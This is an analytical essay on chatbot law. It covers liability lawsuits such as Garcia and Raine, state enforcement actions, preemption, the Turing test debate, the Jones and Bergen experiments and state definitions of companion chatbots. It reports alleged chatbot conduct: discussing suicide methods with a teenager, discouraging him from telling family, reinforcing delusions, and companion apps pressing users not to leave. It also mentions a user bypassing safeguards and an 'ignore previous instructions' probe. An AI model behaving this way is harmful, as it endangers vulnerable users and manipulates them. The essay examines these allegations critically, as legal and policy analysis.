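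The negligence claim survived because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control. A claim under Florida's deceptive trade practices law also survived. The judge, reading the complaint closely, found that it alleged Sewell believed the characters were real, but not that he believed the therapist characters held a licence. A private claim for deception requires someone who was deceived, which is one reason legislators might prefer to ban the false statement itself. Only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress failed outright, partly because the conduct was directed at Sewell and not at his mother.

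Eric Goldman, a law professor who follows internet cases, was sceptical of what the ruling would lead to. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on his blog, raises the possibility that early wins like this one give claimants false hope, and also the opposite possibility, that such suits extinguish the AI industry. This case won't resolve the question, because Google and Character.AI settled in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* (2026), which doesn't give the terms. The ruling is one trial judge's view of a complaint, and there was no verdict on whether the app was defective or caused the death.

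Some legislators would rather settle the product question by statute. Bloomberg Government describes a model bill, endorsed by more than 70 organisations, that would classify chatbots as products, set liability standards and let a state attorney general write safety rules. Lawmakers in Arizona and Vermont had introduced versions of it by February 2026.

### Raine v. OpenAI and the state suits

*Garcia* concerned a companion app. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court over ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They alleged that ChatGPT had gone from helping Adam with homework to discussing methods of suicide with him, and had discouraged him from turning to his family. They claimed strict product liability for defective design and failure to warn, as well as negligence. They blamed design features including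 ChatGPT's memory, its human-sounding empathy and its tendency to agree with the user. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It said that Adam had bypassed its safeguards in breach of the terms of use, and that ChatGPT had told him many times to seek help.

This case is simpler than *Garcia* in one way, because OpenAI both trained the model and runs the product, so nobody needs to argue over who made which part. Causation is no easier to prove, because a jury would have to decide what a troubled teenager would have done without the chatbot and what to make of a system that recommended a helpline and then continued the conversation.

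State attorneys general can avoid some of that difficulty by suing under consumer-protection laws, which usually let a state seek penalties and court orders without showing that the company's conduct caused a particular person's death. Kentucky was the first state to sue Character.AI, in January 2026, for alleged data privacy violations and unfair and deceptive practices. Florida sued OpenAI in June. On 14 October eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts: Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that all but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, and that 42 attorneys general had joined the litigation against Meta in 2023. It also mentions a suit by British Columbia and dozens of private suits.

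The October complaints accuse ChatGPT of giving dangerous medical advice, reinforcing delusions and coaching people to hurt themselves or others. Arizona adds that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities. The states also accuse OpenAI of misleading the public about how well it tests for safety, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). This second accusation is easier to fit into existing law because it concerns what a company said about its product. A court could uphold it without deciding whether ChatGPT's replies are speech, a product or something else.

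OpenAI answered that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry, not just one company. It introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. Fortune points out that all the incidents in the complaint may predate that version. The states say it is far from clear that the current product is safer, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media has found that some of the new protections do not work as intended. The claims in the complaint are still allegations. The states have a precedent for pursuing the case, because in August Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement and stronger protections for children after nearly every state had brought claims over its social media platforms.

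### Risky agents without intentions

Rivers did not have to decide what Air Canada's chatbot meant by its reply, but in other areas of law, liability depends on the speaker's state of mind. A politician who sues for defamation in the United States must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the chance that it was. If software has no state of mind, a company might escape liability by replacing a person with a program.

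Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose that the law should either ascribe an intention to the program, by presuming that it intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does, or judge its conduct by an outside standard such as reasonable care. Both ideas have precedents. Contract law already interprets what someone says by what a reasonable person would take them to mean, and negligence law judges conduct by what a reasonable person would have done.

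Under this scheme, people and companies are liable rather than the program itself, and they can be liable in three ways. A company answers for what the program does on its behalf, as an employer does for staff. It also answers for carelessness in designing, training or supervising the program. If it hosts a program for others to use, it must make that program reasonably safe in ordinary circumstances. A company should never have a lower duty of care because it used software where it could have used a person. Anna's operator would therefore have to meet whatever standard applies to a company that has a nurse talk to callers.

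Ayres and Balkin consider a user who asks a language model to list a named person's crimes and receives a list of crimes that never happened. They think it makes no sense to ask whether the model acted with malice. They compare the model to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist, because it does not research a story and check its sources. The designer should have chosen training material with care, tested the model, filtered harmful output, kept the safeguards up to date and warned users when the risk of falsehood was high. A warning alone would not excuse a poor design. Where one company trains the model, another adapts it and a third offers it to the public, each owes a duty that fits its part. Ordinary defamation law can mostly deal with a user who prompts for defamatory material and publishes it, because that user is a human being with intentions.

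Lawyers disagree about whether the word "agent" helps here. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI systems cannot legally be agents under the common law, and quotes one critic who says agency law "needlessly complicates" the response to algorithms' unexpected behavior. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) also advises against applying agency law directly to what is "fundamentally software", but uses it to identify harms to avoid, such as an agent exceeding its authority. Ayres and Balkin take a similar view, saying that AI programs are *like* agents but concluding that the law should look at the people behind the technology and not at its independent agency.

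An alternative is to put legal duties on the AI system itself. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes proposals to do this with a "reasonable robot" standard or a legal definition of an algorithm's intent. It also warns that systems that obey laws written for humans could still do damage, for example by rapidly making billions of individually harmless decisions. For present chatbots, the more practical problem is that if the duty fell on the software, an injured user would have nobody to collect compensation from.

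The most serious objection to Ayres and Balkin is that legal risk can make speakers too cautious. Courts require proof of a guilty mind in some speech cases because people who fear a legal mistake will keep quiet, and the public then loses true and useful statements along with false ones. Ayres and Balkin reply that a program has no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened into silence. They add that considering the people who want to read its answers does not change the result, because free-speech law generally gives the same protection whether one starts from the speaker or the listener. A newspaper that knowingly libels a politician, for example, is liable even if its readers want the story.

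This is right about the program but ignores the company, which fear of liability can easily make too cautious. A nervous operator might block every question about a politician's criminal record, even when the record is real. Ayres and Balkin's standard of reasonable care is a better answer. It does not require a model that never errs, so a company that had tested and filtered sensibly would not be liable for each mistake. A court weighing risk against usefulness could also count the blocked answers as a loss of usefulness. Some overcaution would remain, because a company cannot know in advance what a jury will find reasonable. For copyright, Ayres and Balkin suggest a safe harbour, under which a company that takes listed precautions keeps its defence. A legislature could reduce the uncertainty for chatbots in the same way.

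Their rule has another limit, which matters more for companions. It gives the operator the duty a human in the same role would have, and a human friend who says "don't go yet" has broken no duty. A court could still ask whether the company designed the product with reasonable care, as the *Garcia* court was ready to do. But if legislators think a machine that says this to a million people every night should face a stricter rule than a friend does, they will have to enact one.

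### The free-speech objection

Any such rule is open to challenge under the First Amendment, which limits how far American governments, and courts in private lawsuits, can restrict or compel speech. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, supported an early appeal in *Garcia*. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argues that AI is now an integral tool for communicating, finding information and creating knowledge, so whether its output is protected matters well beyond one app. FIRE's case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, criticises the judge for giving the constitutional issues only "a cursory analysis".

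*Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, reports that the company's lawyers argued that courts have consistently dismissed claims against media and technology companies over allegedly harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. They also argued that the changes Garcia wanted would infringe other users' right to interact with the characters. Millions of adults use these apps for stories and role-play, and they would find a character much duller if it could say nothing harmful to a distressed 14-year-old.

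The objection has less force against a duty to disclose. In *Zauderer* (1985) the Supreme Court allowed a state to require purely factual and uncontroversial information in advertising, if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. "You are talking to an AI" is a fact that no operator can seriously dispute. A requirement is harder to defend when the message is more of a judgement. California also makes operators warn that companion chatbots may be unsuitable for some minors, and a company could argue that this forces it to voice a contested opinion. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) the Court ruled against California over notices that it had required pregnancy centres to display.

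Limits on output are more open to constitutional challenge, at least if courts decide that output is speech. A law that singles out speech for its content normally has to serve a compelling interest and restrict no more than it needs to. California failed that test in 2011, when the Supreme Court struck down its ban on selling violent video games to children. A rule against encouraging a child to commit suicide would serve a far stronger interest, with much better evidence of what it prevents. A rule against pressing adults to stay when they say goodbye would be harder to defend. The state could improve its chances by regulating design, such as by requiring an age check or a setting that turns off unprompted messages, since the *Garcia* court found design much easier to deal with than expression. Companies will argue, sometimes correctly, that changing the design also changes what users can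 hear.

Litigation over state AI laws has not yet settled these questions. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the federal Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which dealt with automated decisions in areas such as hiring and lending rather than with chatbots specifically. Colorado replaced it in May 2026 with a milder law based on notices, before any court had ruled. Legislators can learn from this that a well-funded challenge may change a law without producing a judgment.

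### Federal preemption

States also have to consider preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject. The Trump administration has been trying for a year to preempt state AI laws but has not yet succeeded. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that none of the main attempts so far is a statute. The president issued an order, the White House sent Congress a framework for legislation, and an agency drafted a policy statement.

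President Trump's December 2025 order created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain federal broadband funds. The framework, which followed in March 2026, called for Congress to set a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, sought comments on a statement that a federal regulatory scheme preempts a law like Colorado's to the extent that the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has disputed each move, arguing that neither a president nor the commission can cancel state laws. EPIC has the stronger argument on the order, because an order can direct federal lawyers to sue, but a court has to decide whether the state law is invalid. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June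 that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning.

Congress, unlike the president, could displace state AI laws. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes a June House draft that would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years. As of December, the leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. It would stop states from putting new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would not affect general law, protections for minors, or rules for deployers and users. In November Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which states could enforce laws that protect people more than the federal one. Democrats take control of the House in January, which makes that version more likely there, but the bill would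 still need the president's signature.

As drafted, the FRONTIER Act would leave most chatbot laws in place, because they put their duties on operators and many of them protect minors. Its effect is less certain for companies such as OpenAI that both train a model and run the chatbot. Broadband Breakfast asks whether the Act's exceptions would hold if courts read "developer" broadly. A state that wants its chatbot law to survive has good reason to place each duty on the company as operator, including duties about what it must tell users, when its product may send a message, and what it must do when a user mentions suicide.

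## Decide what passing for human proves

A law that puts duties on operators must still specify which chatbots those duties cover. One famous test is whether people can tell the chatbot from a human. Language models now pass it in experiments, and a bill could easily adopt it as a threshold. Passing is good evidence that people will mistake the system for a person in similar settings. Philosophers dispute whether it is evidence of thought, and it is almost no evidence about harm to people who know they are talking to a chatbot.

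### Turing's imitation game

The threshold comes from the mathematician Alan Turing, who in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game for three players. A man and a woman sit in one room and an interrogator in another. The interrogator knows them only as X and Y and types questions to both to work out which is which. The man tries to make the interrogator answer wrongly, so if asked about his hair, he may describe a woman's haircut. The woman tries to help the interrogator, but whatever she says to show that she is the woman, the man can say too.

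Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part as when the players were a man and a woman. If so, the machine passes. He later described the game with a man in the woman's place. Wheeler (2020), in *Deceptive Appearances*, notes that scholars still debate whether the sex of the human player matters at this stage. In modern experiments, the interrogator is generally asked to identify the human, regardless of sex.

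The players type their answers because Turing did not want to penalise a machine for its voice or looks. Almost any topic is allowed. In his specimen dialogue, the witness declines to write a sonnet, finds a checkmate, and takes about thirty seconds to add 34957 to 70764, giving an answer of 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing later remarks that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic because its accuracy would otherwise give it away, so a machine has to deceive the interrogator to play well.

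The numbers people attach to the Turing test come from a forecast. Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questions. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this prediction about machines around the year 2000 was separate from the test's criterion. A bill that defined "indistinguishable from a human" as fooling 30% of judges for five minutes would make Turing's guess about the progress of computing a legal standard.

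The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in 1949 that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that, by this standard, the only way to know that a machine or another person thinks is to be that machine or person. People avoid this conclusion, he said, through a "polite convention that everyone thinks". He compared the imitation game to an oral exam that tests whether a student understands something or has learned it by rote. His imaginary candidate explains that "a spring day" would not scan in Shakespeare's line about a summer's day, and that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day, even though Christmas is a winter's day.

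Turing's argument works against anyone who demands certainty about other minds, but less well against someone who believes other people have feelings partly because they have similar bodies and brains, and not only because of how they converse. Turing thought his question could be answered without first explaining consciousness, which he did not claim to have done.

### The Chinese room and the stored conversation

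In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) argues that a machine could pass for human and still understand nothing. He imagines himself locked in a room with batches of writing in Chinese, which he does not know, and rules in English that tell him which symbols to hand out in response to those that come in, going only by their shapes. People outside believe they are asking him questions about a story, and if the rules are good enough, they cannot tell his answers from a native speaker's. Searle still does not understand a word of Chinese, and he argues that a computer running the same program would not either, because it has nothing that he lacks.

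Some researchers replied that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rules and scratch paper, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. A critic can insist that the man is running something that understands Chinese even though he does not. Searle replied that the only reason to believe this is that the answers are good, and the dispute is about whether good answers are enough to show understanding.

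Both sides agree on what answers the room would give, so examining them cannot settle the dispute. It therefore matters less to a regulator than to a philosopher. If someone outside the room asks in Chinese how many tablets to take and receives the wrong number, the danger is the same whether or not anything in the room understood the question.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores its conversations in advance. A person can type only a finite number of different strings of sentences in an hour, so a huge team of programmers lists every string that reads as a conversation in which one side makes sense. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine randomly picks a stored conversation that begins with that sentence and prints the second sentence. After the interrogator replies, it does the same with conversations that begin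 with those three sentences, and so on until the hour is up. The machine can answer anything sensibly, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster".

He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. He compares this to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. The man's games look brilliant until someone finds out how he does it.

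Nobody could build Block's machine. Even if the interrogator had only ten things to say at each of fifty turns, the programmers would have to prepare for 10<sup>50</sup> conversations, roughly the number of atoms in the Earth. Block only needs the machine to be possible in principle, because he is criticising a definition of intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processes, shows this. If that is right, a better test of conversation might be enough to identify intelligence.

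The argument may still matter in court. When Block's machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. A person also wrote Anna's lines, but not a language model's. A court deciding who was at fault may therefore need to know how a chatbot produced its words, even though a patient's belief depends only on the words themselves.

Block also had a simpler objection, that human judges might reject an intelligent machine for its mechanical style or be fooled by a mindless one, as some people were by ELIZA. He thought it silly to let the nature of thought depend on how gullible people are. This is a strong objection to using the Turing test to define intelligence, but it doesn't apply to a law about false beliefs, which has to take people's gullibility into account.

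### Proudfoot's reading of the test

Searle and Block took the Turing test to express behaviourism, the view that thinking is nothing more than behaving as if one thinks. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Turing Test* describes two other readings. In one, passing is inconclusive evidence about what is going on inside the machine. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot proposed the other, in which whether a machine thinks depends partly on how people respond to it.

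Proudfoot (2022), in *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'*, starts from a 1948 report in which Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept" and wrote that whether people see intelligence in something depends on their own "state of mind and training" no less than on what the thing is like. She takes this to mean that intelligence is *response-dependent*, as many philosophers think colour is. In Wheeler's example, a thing is red if it appears red to a certain kind of observer in specified conditions. On Proudfoot's account of Turing, a computer thinks if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an imitation game with no limits on topic. The words "in the actual world" exclude Block's machine. She makes the condition sufficient but not necessary, because Turing allowed that an intelligent machine might fail the game.

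Her reading explains some odd features of the game, such as the hidden rival and the lying. Someone who only wanted to measure a computer's abilities could set it a series of tasks without either. The rival makes sense if the interrogator's reaction is what counts, because an interrogator who tends to see a mind in everything will see one in both players and still have to choose between them.

Some critics object that this leaves intelligence to subjective opinion. Proudfoot replies that specifying the observer and the conditions screens out individual bias, and that Turing called it absurd to settle the question with a Gallup poll. Wheeler agrees that Turing held a response-dependent view, but in his version the responses only fix which things the word "intelligent" refers to, and the nature of those things remains to be discovered.

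An interaction-based definition of a chatbot resembles Proudfoot's criterion because both depend on the exchange between the system and a person, not on the system's inner workings or its maker's purpose. Like that criterion, the definition must specify an observer, because "appears human" means little in a statute without specifying to whom and in what circumstances. Turing's average interrogator resembles the reasonable consumer, the standard courts use to decide whether an advertisement misleads.

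The resemblance is only partial, because New York's definition depends on what the system does, which an inspector can check without finding out how anyone reacted. If coverage depended on users' reactions, an operator could not be sure before launch whether the law applied to its product. Wheeler's version suggests that a legislature could avoid this problem by using people's reactions to discover which features create the impression of a person, and then writing those features into the definition.

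### The three-player experiment

The Loebner Prize was an annual contest in which expert human judges assessed programs. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) recounts that the contest ended in 2020 without anyone having won the grand prize. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, reported that language models had passed Turing's three-player version of the test. Their published paper, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), adds a longer version of the experiment.

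The participants were 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each interrogator saw a split screen, with a human on one side and an AI system on the other, and knew that one of the two was a machine. After at most five minutes, the interrogator chose the one that seemed human. Participants spent four rounds as the interrogator and four as the human witness. There were 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages. The *win rate* is the share of games in which the interrogator picked the AI as the human, so random guessing would give 50%.

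OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 each played under two sets of instructions. The plain set told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human and supplied background such as recent news. The persona set also told it to answer as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. An older model, GPT-4o, played with only the plain instructions, and ELIZA ran its 1960s script.

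| System | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, plain | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, plain | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, plain | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. Without it, the model did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. ELIZA's low score shows that interrogators were not choosing at random. The 73% win rate is probably near the best these models could achieve, since Jones and Bergen chose the persona and both main models because they performed best in a trial of five prompts and seven models.

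Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time. Reversing their verdicts would have been right equally often, so the model did differ noticeably from the humans, but interrogators misinterpreted the difference. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human, or departs from their idea of an AI. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect from an AI.

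Most interrogators made small talk. They tested knowledge or reasoning, the kind of question Turing had in mind, in only 12% of games, and asked outright whether the witness was human in 19%. The most accurate interrogators typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, but few tried this. Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots made interrogators consistently better.

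Instructions also mattered in earlier experiments with a single witness. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, the same GPT-4 model passed between 6% and 50% of the time, depending on the prompt. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, GPT-4o with a persona passed 77% of the time, compared with 71% for real people. These figures are not directly comparable with the table, because interrogators saw only one witness at a time, with no human alongside for comparison.

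### Longer games and other judges

To test whether five minutes was too short to expose a machine, Jones and Bergen ran 396 fifteen-minute games with 205 new participants from Prolific. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, Llama 56% and ELIZA 17%. On the same website, Llama had won 65% of the five-minute games and ELIZA 27%. The extra time may have helped interrogators a little, but they still could not identify either language model better than chance.

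Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish because it is scarcer in training data than English and its everyday speech differs a good deal from its formal writing. To reduce the experimenter's influence, they gave ChatGPT 5.2 the participants' description of the game and let it write its own role instructions, adding only that each answer should be about as long as the human's. Thirty-six participants finished the experiment. Of the final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong, and 3 counted as undecided because the judge had no confidence in the choice.

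This is close to chance, but 36 verdicts are too few to rule out a moderate advantage for either side. The games fell short of the long test that critics want, even though they had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. Participants were judging and answering at once, and each judge asked only about five questions on average. The fifteen-minute American games contained far more conversation, with a median of 22 messages to and from each witness.

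The Finnish judges did worst when they relied on language, often because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author. Questions about memories, feelings and tastes worked better. Segersven and Henttonen argue that a test's result depends on the judge's knowledge of a community as well as the model's fluency. They cite an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model knew the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. But climbers are not AI experts, and Jones and Bergen still list tests with experts in AI or psychology, and tests lasting several hours, as future work.

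Whether a system passes for human also depends on the medium. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested spoken dialogue, and human judges were right about 73% of the time. Turing had kept voices out of his game, and for now a voice seems to give listeners extra clues. The same experiment also tested nine AI models as judges. They were right 45% of the time on average, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 63% of the time, so a regulator could not have used them to replace human judges.

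### What a drafter can use

A win rate depends on the model, its instructions, the judges, the length of the conversation and the medium, so a statute cannot sensibly list the models that pass. GPT-4.5 passed as an introverted teenager but failed with plain instructions, and Llama with its persona beat the human more often than not among Prolific workers but not among students. A regulator who wants to know whether customers will mistake a support chatbot for a member of staff has to test that product with the operator's hidden instructions in place and with people like its customers. The regulator would have to repeat the test whenever the operator rewrote the persona.

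Passing the test is also the wrong threshold for a legal duty. A law that applied only to chatbots with a win rate of at least 50% would exempt ELIZA, which won 23% of its games against a live human. Many of those wins may have been luck, since ELIZA would also have won 23% if 46% of interrogators had guessed and the rest had known the answer. But a chatbot with a million users can mislead a great many of them even if it fools fewer than half.

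Users are also in a worse position to spot a machine than the interrogators, who knew that one witness was a machine, were trying to catch it, and could compare it with a human. Someone who writes to a stranger on a dating site usually has no such warning. The experiments probably understate how often people mistake a machine for a human when they haven't been warned.

They do give good support to laws that make operators disclose that a chatbot is AI. Experience with chatbots did not reliably help, so legislators cannot rely on familiarity with the technology to protect users. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* quotes Jones as saying people should be "much less confident" that a stranger online is human. Bergen worries about bots that persuade people to hand over their social security numbers, vote for a party or buy a product.

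Jones and Bergen go further, writing that the worst harms are likely to occur where people do not know they are dealing with an AI. The Raines' lawsuit gives reason to doubt this, because the design features they blame can affect a user who knows that ChatGPT is an AI.

A companion app with "AI" at the top of every screen would lose every imitation game because the interrogator could read the label, but it could still send a lonely user pleas not to log off.

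## Choose what the definition looks at

A law meant to cover labelled companion apps needs a definition that doesn't depend on passing for human. State legislatures have tried several definitions. According to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

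Even this count depends on a definition. The Future of Privacy Forum listed five states with chatbot laws in 2025, but only California and New York are among the twelve. Utah and Maine are in a separate list of states with laws solely about mental-health bots, and New Hampshire is in neither list. Most of the twelve laws cover only bots that have human-like features and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Tobey and colleagues found that the laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska are broader, covering any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction".

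### Eleven approaches

By March 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum was tracking 98 chatbot bills in 34 states. In *Chatbot Definitional Approaches*, written for the Forum, Gluck and Fryc (2026) sorted the definitions in state and federal texts into eleven groups. Their labels for companion chatbots match the three kinds of definition introduced earlier, but they call function-based definitions "intent-based", meaning the developer's intent, and interaction-based definitions "behavior-based".

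"Behavior-based" has a second meaning in the typology. Applied to chatbots in general, it describes a system that accepts open-ended input and produces replies nobody wrote in advance. This definition is really capability-based, because it depends on what the system can do.

| What the bill regulates | Approach in the typology | Kind of definition | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any chatbot | Simulates conversation | Interaction-based | Vermont H 783 |
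| Any chatbot | Simulates conversation using AI | Interaction-based, limited by technology | Maine LD 2162 |
| Any chatbot | Open-ended input, replies not predetermined | Capability-based | Iowa HSB 611 |
| Any chatbot | Open to the public, with many exclusions | None of the three: depends on who can use it | Hawaii SB 3001 |
| Any chatbot | Risk and scale | Mixed: human-like replies, likely use by minors, a million monthly users | Utah HB 286 |
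| Companion | Capability | Capability-based | California SB 243 |
| Companion | Behavior | Interaction-based, though New York's text is a hybrid | New York S-3008C |
| Companion | Intent | Function-based | Federal GUARD Act |
| Mental health | AI used to provide therapy | Function-based | Illinois HB 1806 |
| Mental health | Therapeutic purpose | Function-based | Alabama HB 324 |
| Mental health | Therapy-like talk plus the user's belief | Interaction-based, with a test of perception | Pennsylvania HB 2100 |

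Pennsylvania's bill comes closest to Proudfoot's reading of Turing, because coverage depends partly on whether the system creates a reasonable belief that it is providing treatment. Utah's user threshold is much easier to check, but it would exempt a small companion app no matter how attached its users were.

### What the product is for

The GUARD Act, Senate bill 3062, is the typology's model for a function-based definition of a companion. Bills in Oklahoma, Missouri, Hawaii, Virginia and Florida use the same kind of definition. The GUARD Act is still a proposal. Tobey and colleagues wrote in September that Congress was considering multiple chatbot-related proposals, and in late October ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) described Congress as "doing little to regulate AI". If Congress does not pass the bill before the next Congress convenes in January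 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

As Gluck and Fryc summarise it, the definition has two requirements. First, the product must be a chatbot, meaning that it accepts open-ended input and its replies are not predetermined. Anna, the scripted nurse, does not meet this requirement because somebody wrote all her replies in advance. Second, the developer must have designed or marketed the product to simulate an interpersonal or emotional relationship.

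Under "designed or marketed", an enforcer can prove the second step in two ways. Marketing is public, so anyone can collect the advertisements and the app-store description. To prove design, the enforcer needs material that the company holds, including the hidden instructions, the planning documents and the company's measures of the product's success. An attorney general can usually demand documents before suing, but a bereaved parent generally has to get past a motion to dismiss first, as Megan Garcia did. A function-based definition therefore works better when the state enforces it.

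The instructions for Mia, the imaginary companion who loves the user and never steps out of her role, would settle the question at once. An operator who wanted to avoid the law would first advertise Mia as a diary that answers back. It could then cut the instructions until they required only that Mia be warm and curious, and rely on the model to produce the romance. A platform on which users write the characters could argue that it designed a storytelling tool and that a user designed the girlfriend.

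This kind of definition also misses products that became companions without anyone planning it. OpenAI did not design ChatGPT as a companion, but the Raines blame its memory and human-sounding empathy for their son's death. The definition would, however, cover a well-behaved app if its maker advertised it as a friend. Flourish, the wellness app that used none of the six tactics in the goodbye audit, could be covered this way.

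The main advantage of defining a system by its intended purpose and advertising is certainty. A company knows before launch what it built a product for and how it will advertise it, but it can be much less sure what users will get a language model to do.

### What the product can do

California's SB 243, passed as *Companion chatbots* (2025), covers products based on what they can do. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with a natural-language interface that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by having human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions.

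Nearly every modern chatbot meets the first two conditions, so most disputes will be about the third. The statute defines "artificial intelligence" and "video game" but not "social needs". It also introduces the human-like features and the lasting relationship with the words "including by". A claimant would argue that these are examples of how a chatbot can meet social needs, while an operator would argue that they are requirements. "Including" normally introduces examples, which favours the claimant, but a court could decide that the legislature had no reason to mention a lasting relationship unless it mattered. A chatbot that forgets everything between sessions would be covered if these are only examples, but probably not if they are requirements.

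SB 243's wording is clearer about whether an inspector should examine the model or the finished product. A companion chatbot must have an interface, and the duties fall on whoever makes the platform available to users. The model under the phone company's support desk has no interface of its own, so the inspector should test the desk. But if a patient customer can talk the desk into playing Mia after twenty minutes, the desk is in some sense capable of it, and SB 243 does not specify how much coaxing is too much for that capability to count.

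A claimant can prove capability by using the product and does not need to show why the company built it. The user's own chat history may be enough. This suits a law that lets injured people sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The operator still has an advantage if the product has changed since the injury, because it usually holds the only copies of the old instructions and model settings.

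To take Mia outside the statute's definition, her operator would have to do more than rewrite an advertisement. It would have to remove her memory, make her less expressive or restrict her to a narrow subject, and each change would make her worse at the job people pay for. The statute also doesn't count a bot used only for customer service or productivity as a companion, which gives operators another way to avoid regulation.

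Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* says that both states target systems that simulate human-like companionship rather than ordinary task-based chatbots. The Future of Privacy Forum, however, warns that the laws could also cover general-purpose assistants and tutoring tools. Morrison Foerster is probably right about what legislators intended, but the wording covers more than that. People already turn to ChatGPT for company, and it can remember them, which is fairly good evidence that it can meet a social need.

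SB 243 does not cover scripted systems such as Anna, which only look up their next line, because its definition of AI requires a system to infer from its input how to generate output.

### What happens in the exchange

Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to design certain systems so that people know they are dealing with AI. A provider is the company or other body that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026) divide the article's scope into four elements. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

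- *An AI system.* This excludes simple automatic responses such as out-of-office emails and rule-based quick replies.
- *Intended to interact.* The person and the system must be able to exchange information or actions, in a way that is genuinely conversational or responsive. One prompt and one reply can be enough, and either side may start. A spam filter does not interact, even if it collects feedback.
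- *Directly.* The person must deal with the system itself. A customer who talks to an employee, who in turn consults an AI tool, does not interact directly with the AI.
- *With natural persons.* The system must deal with human beings. Calls between two programs do not count if no person is meant to receive the output.

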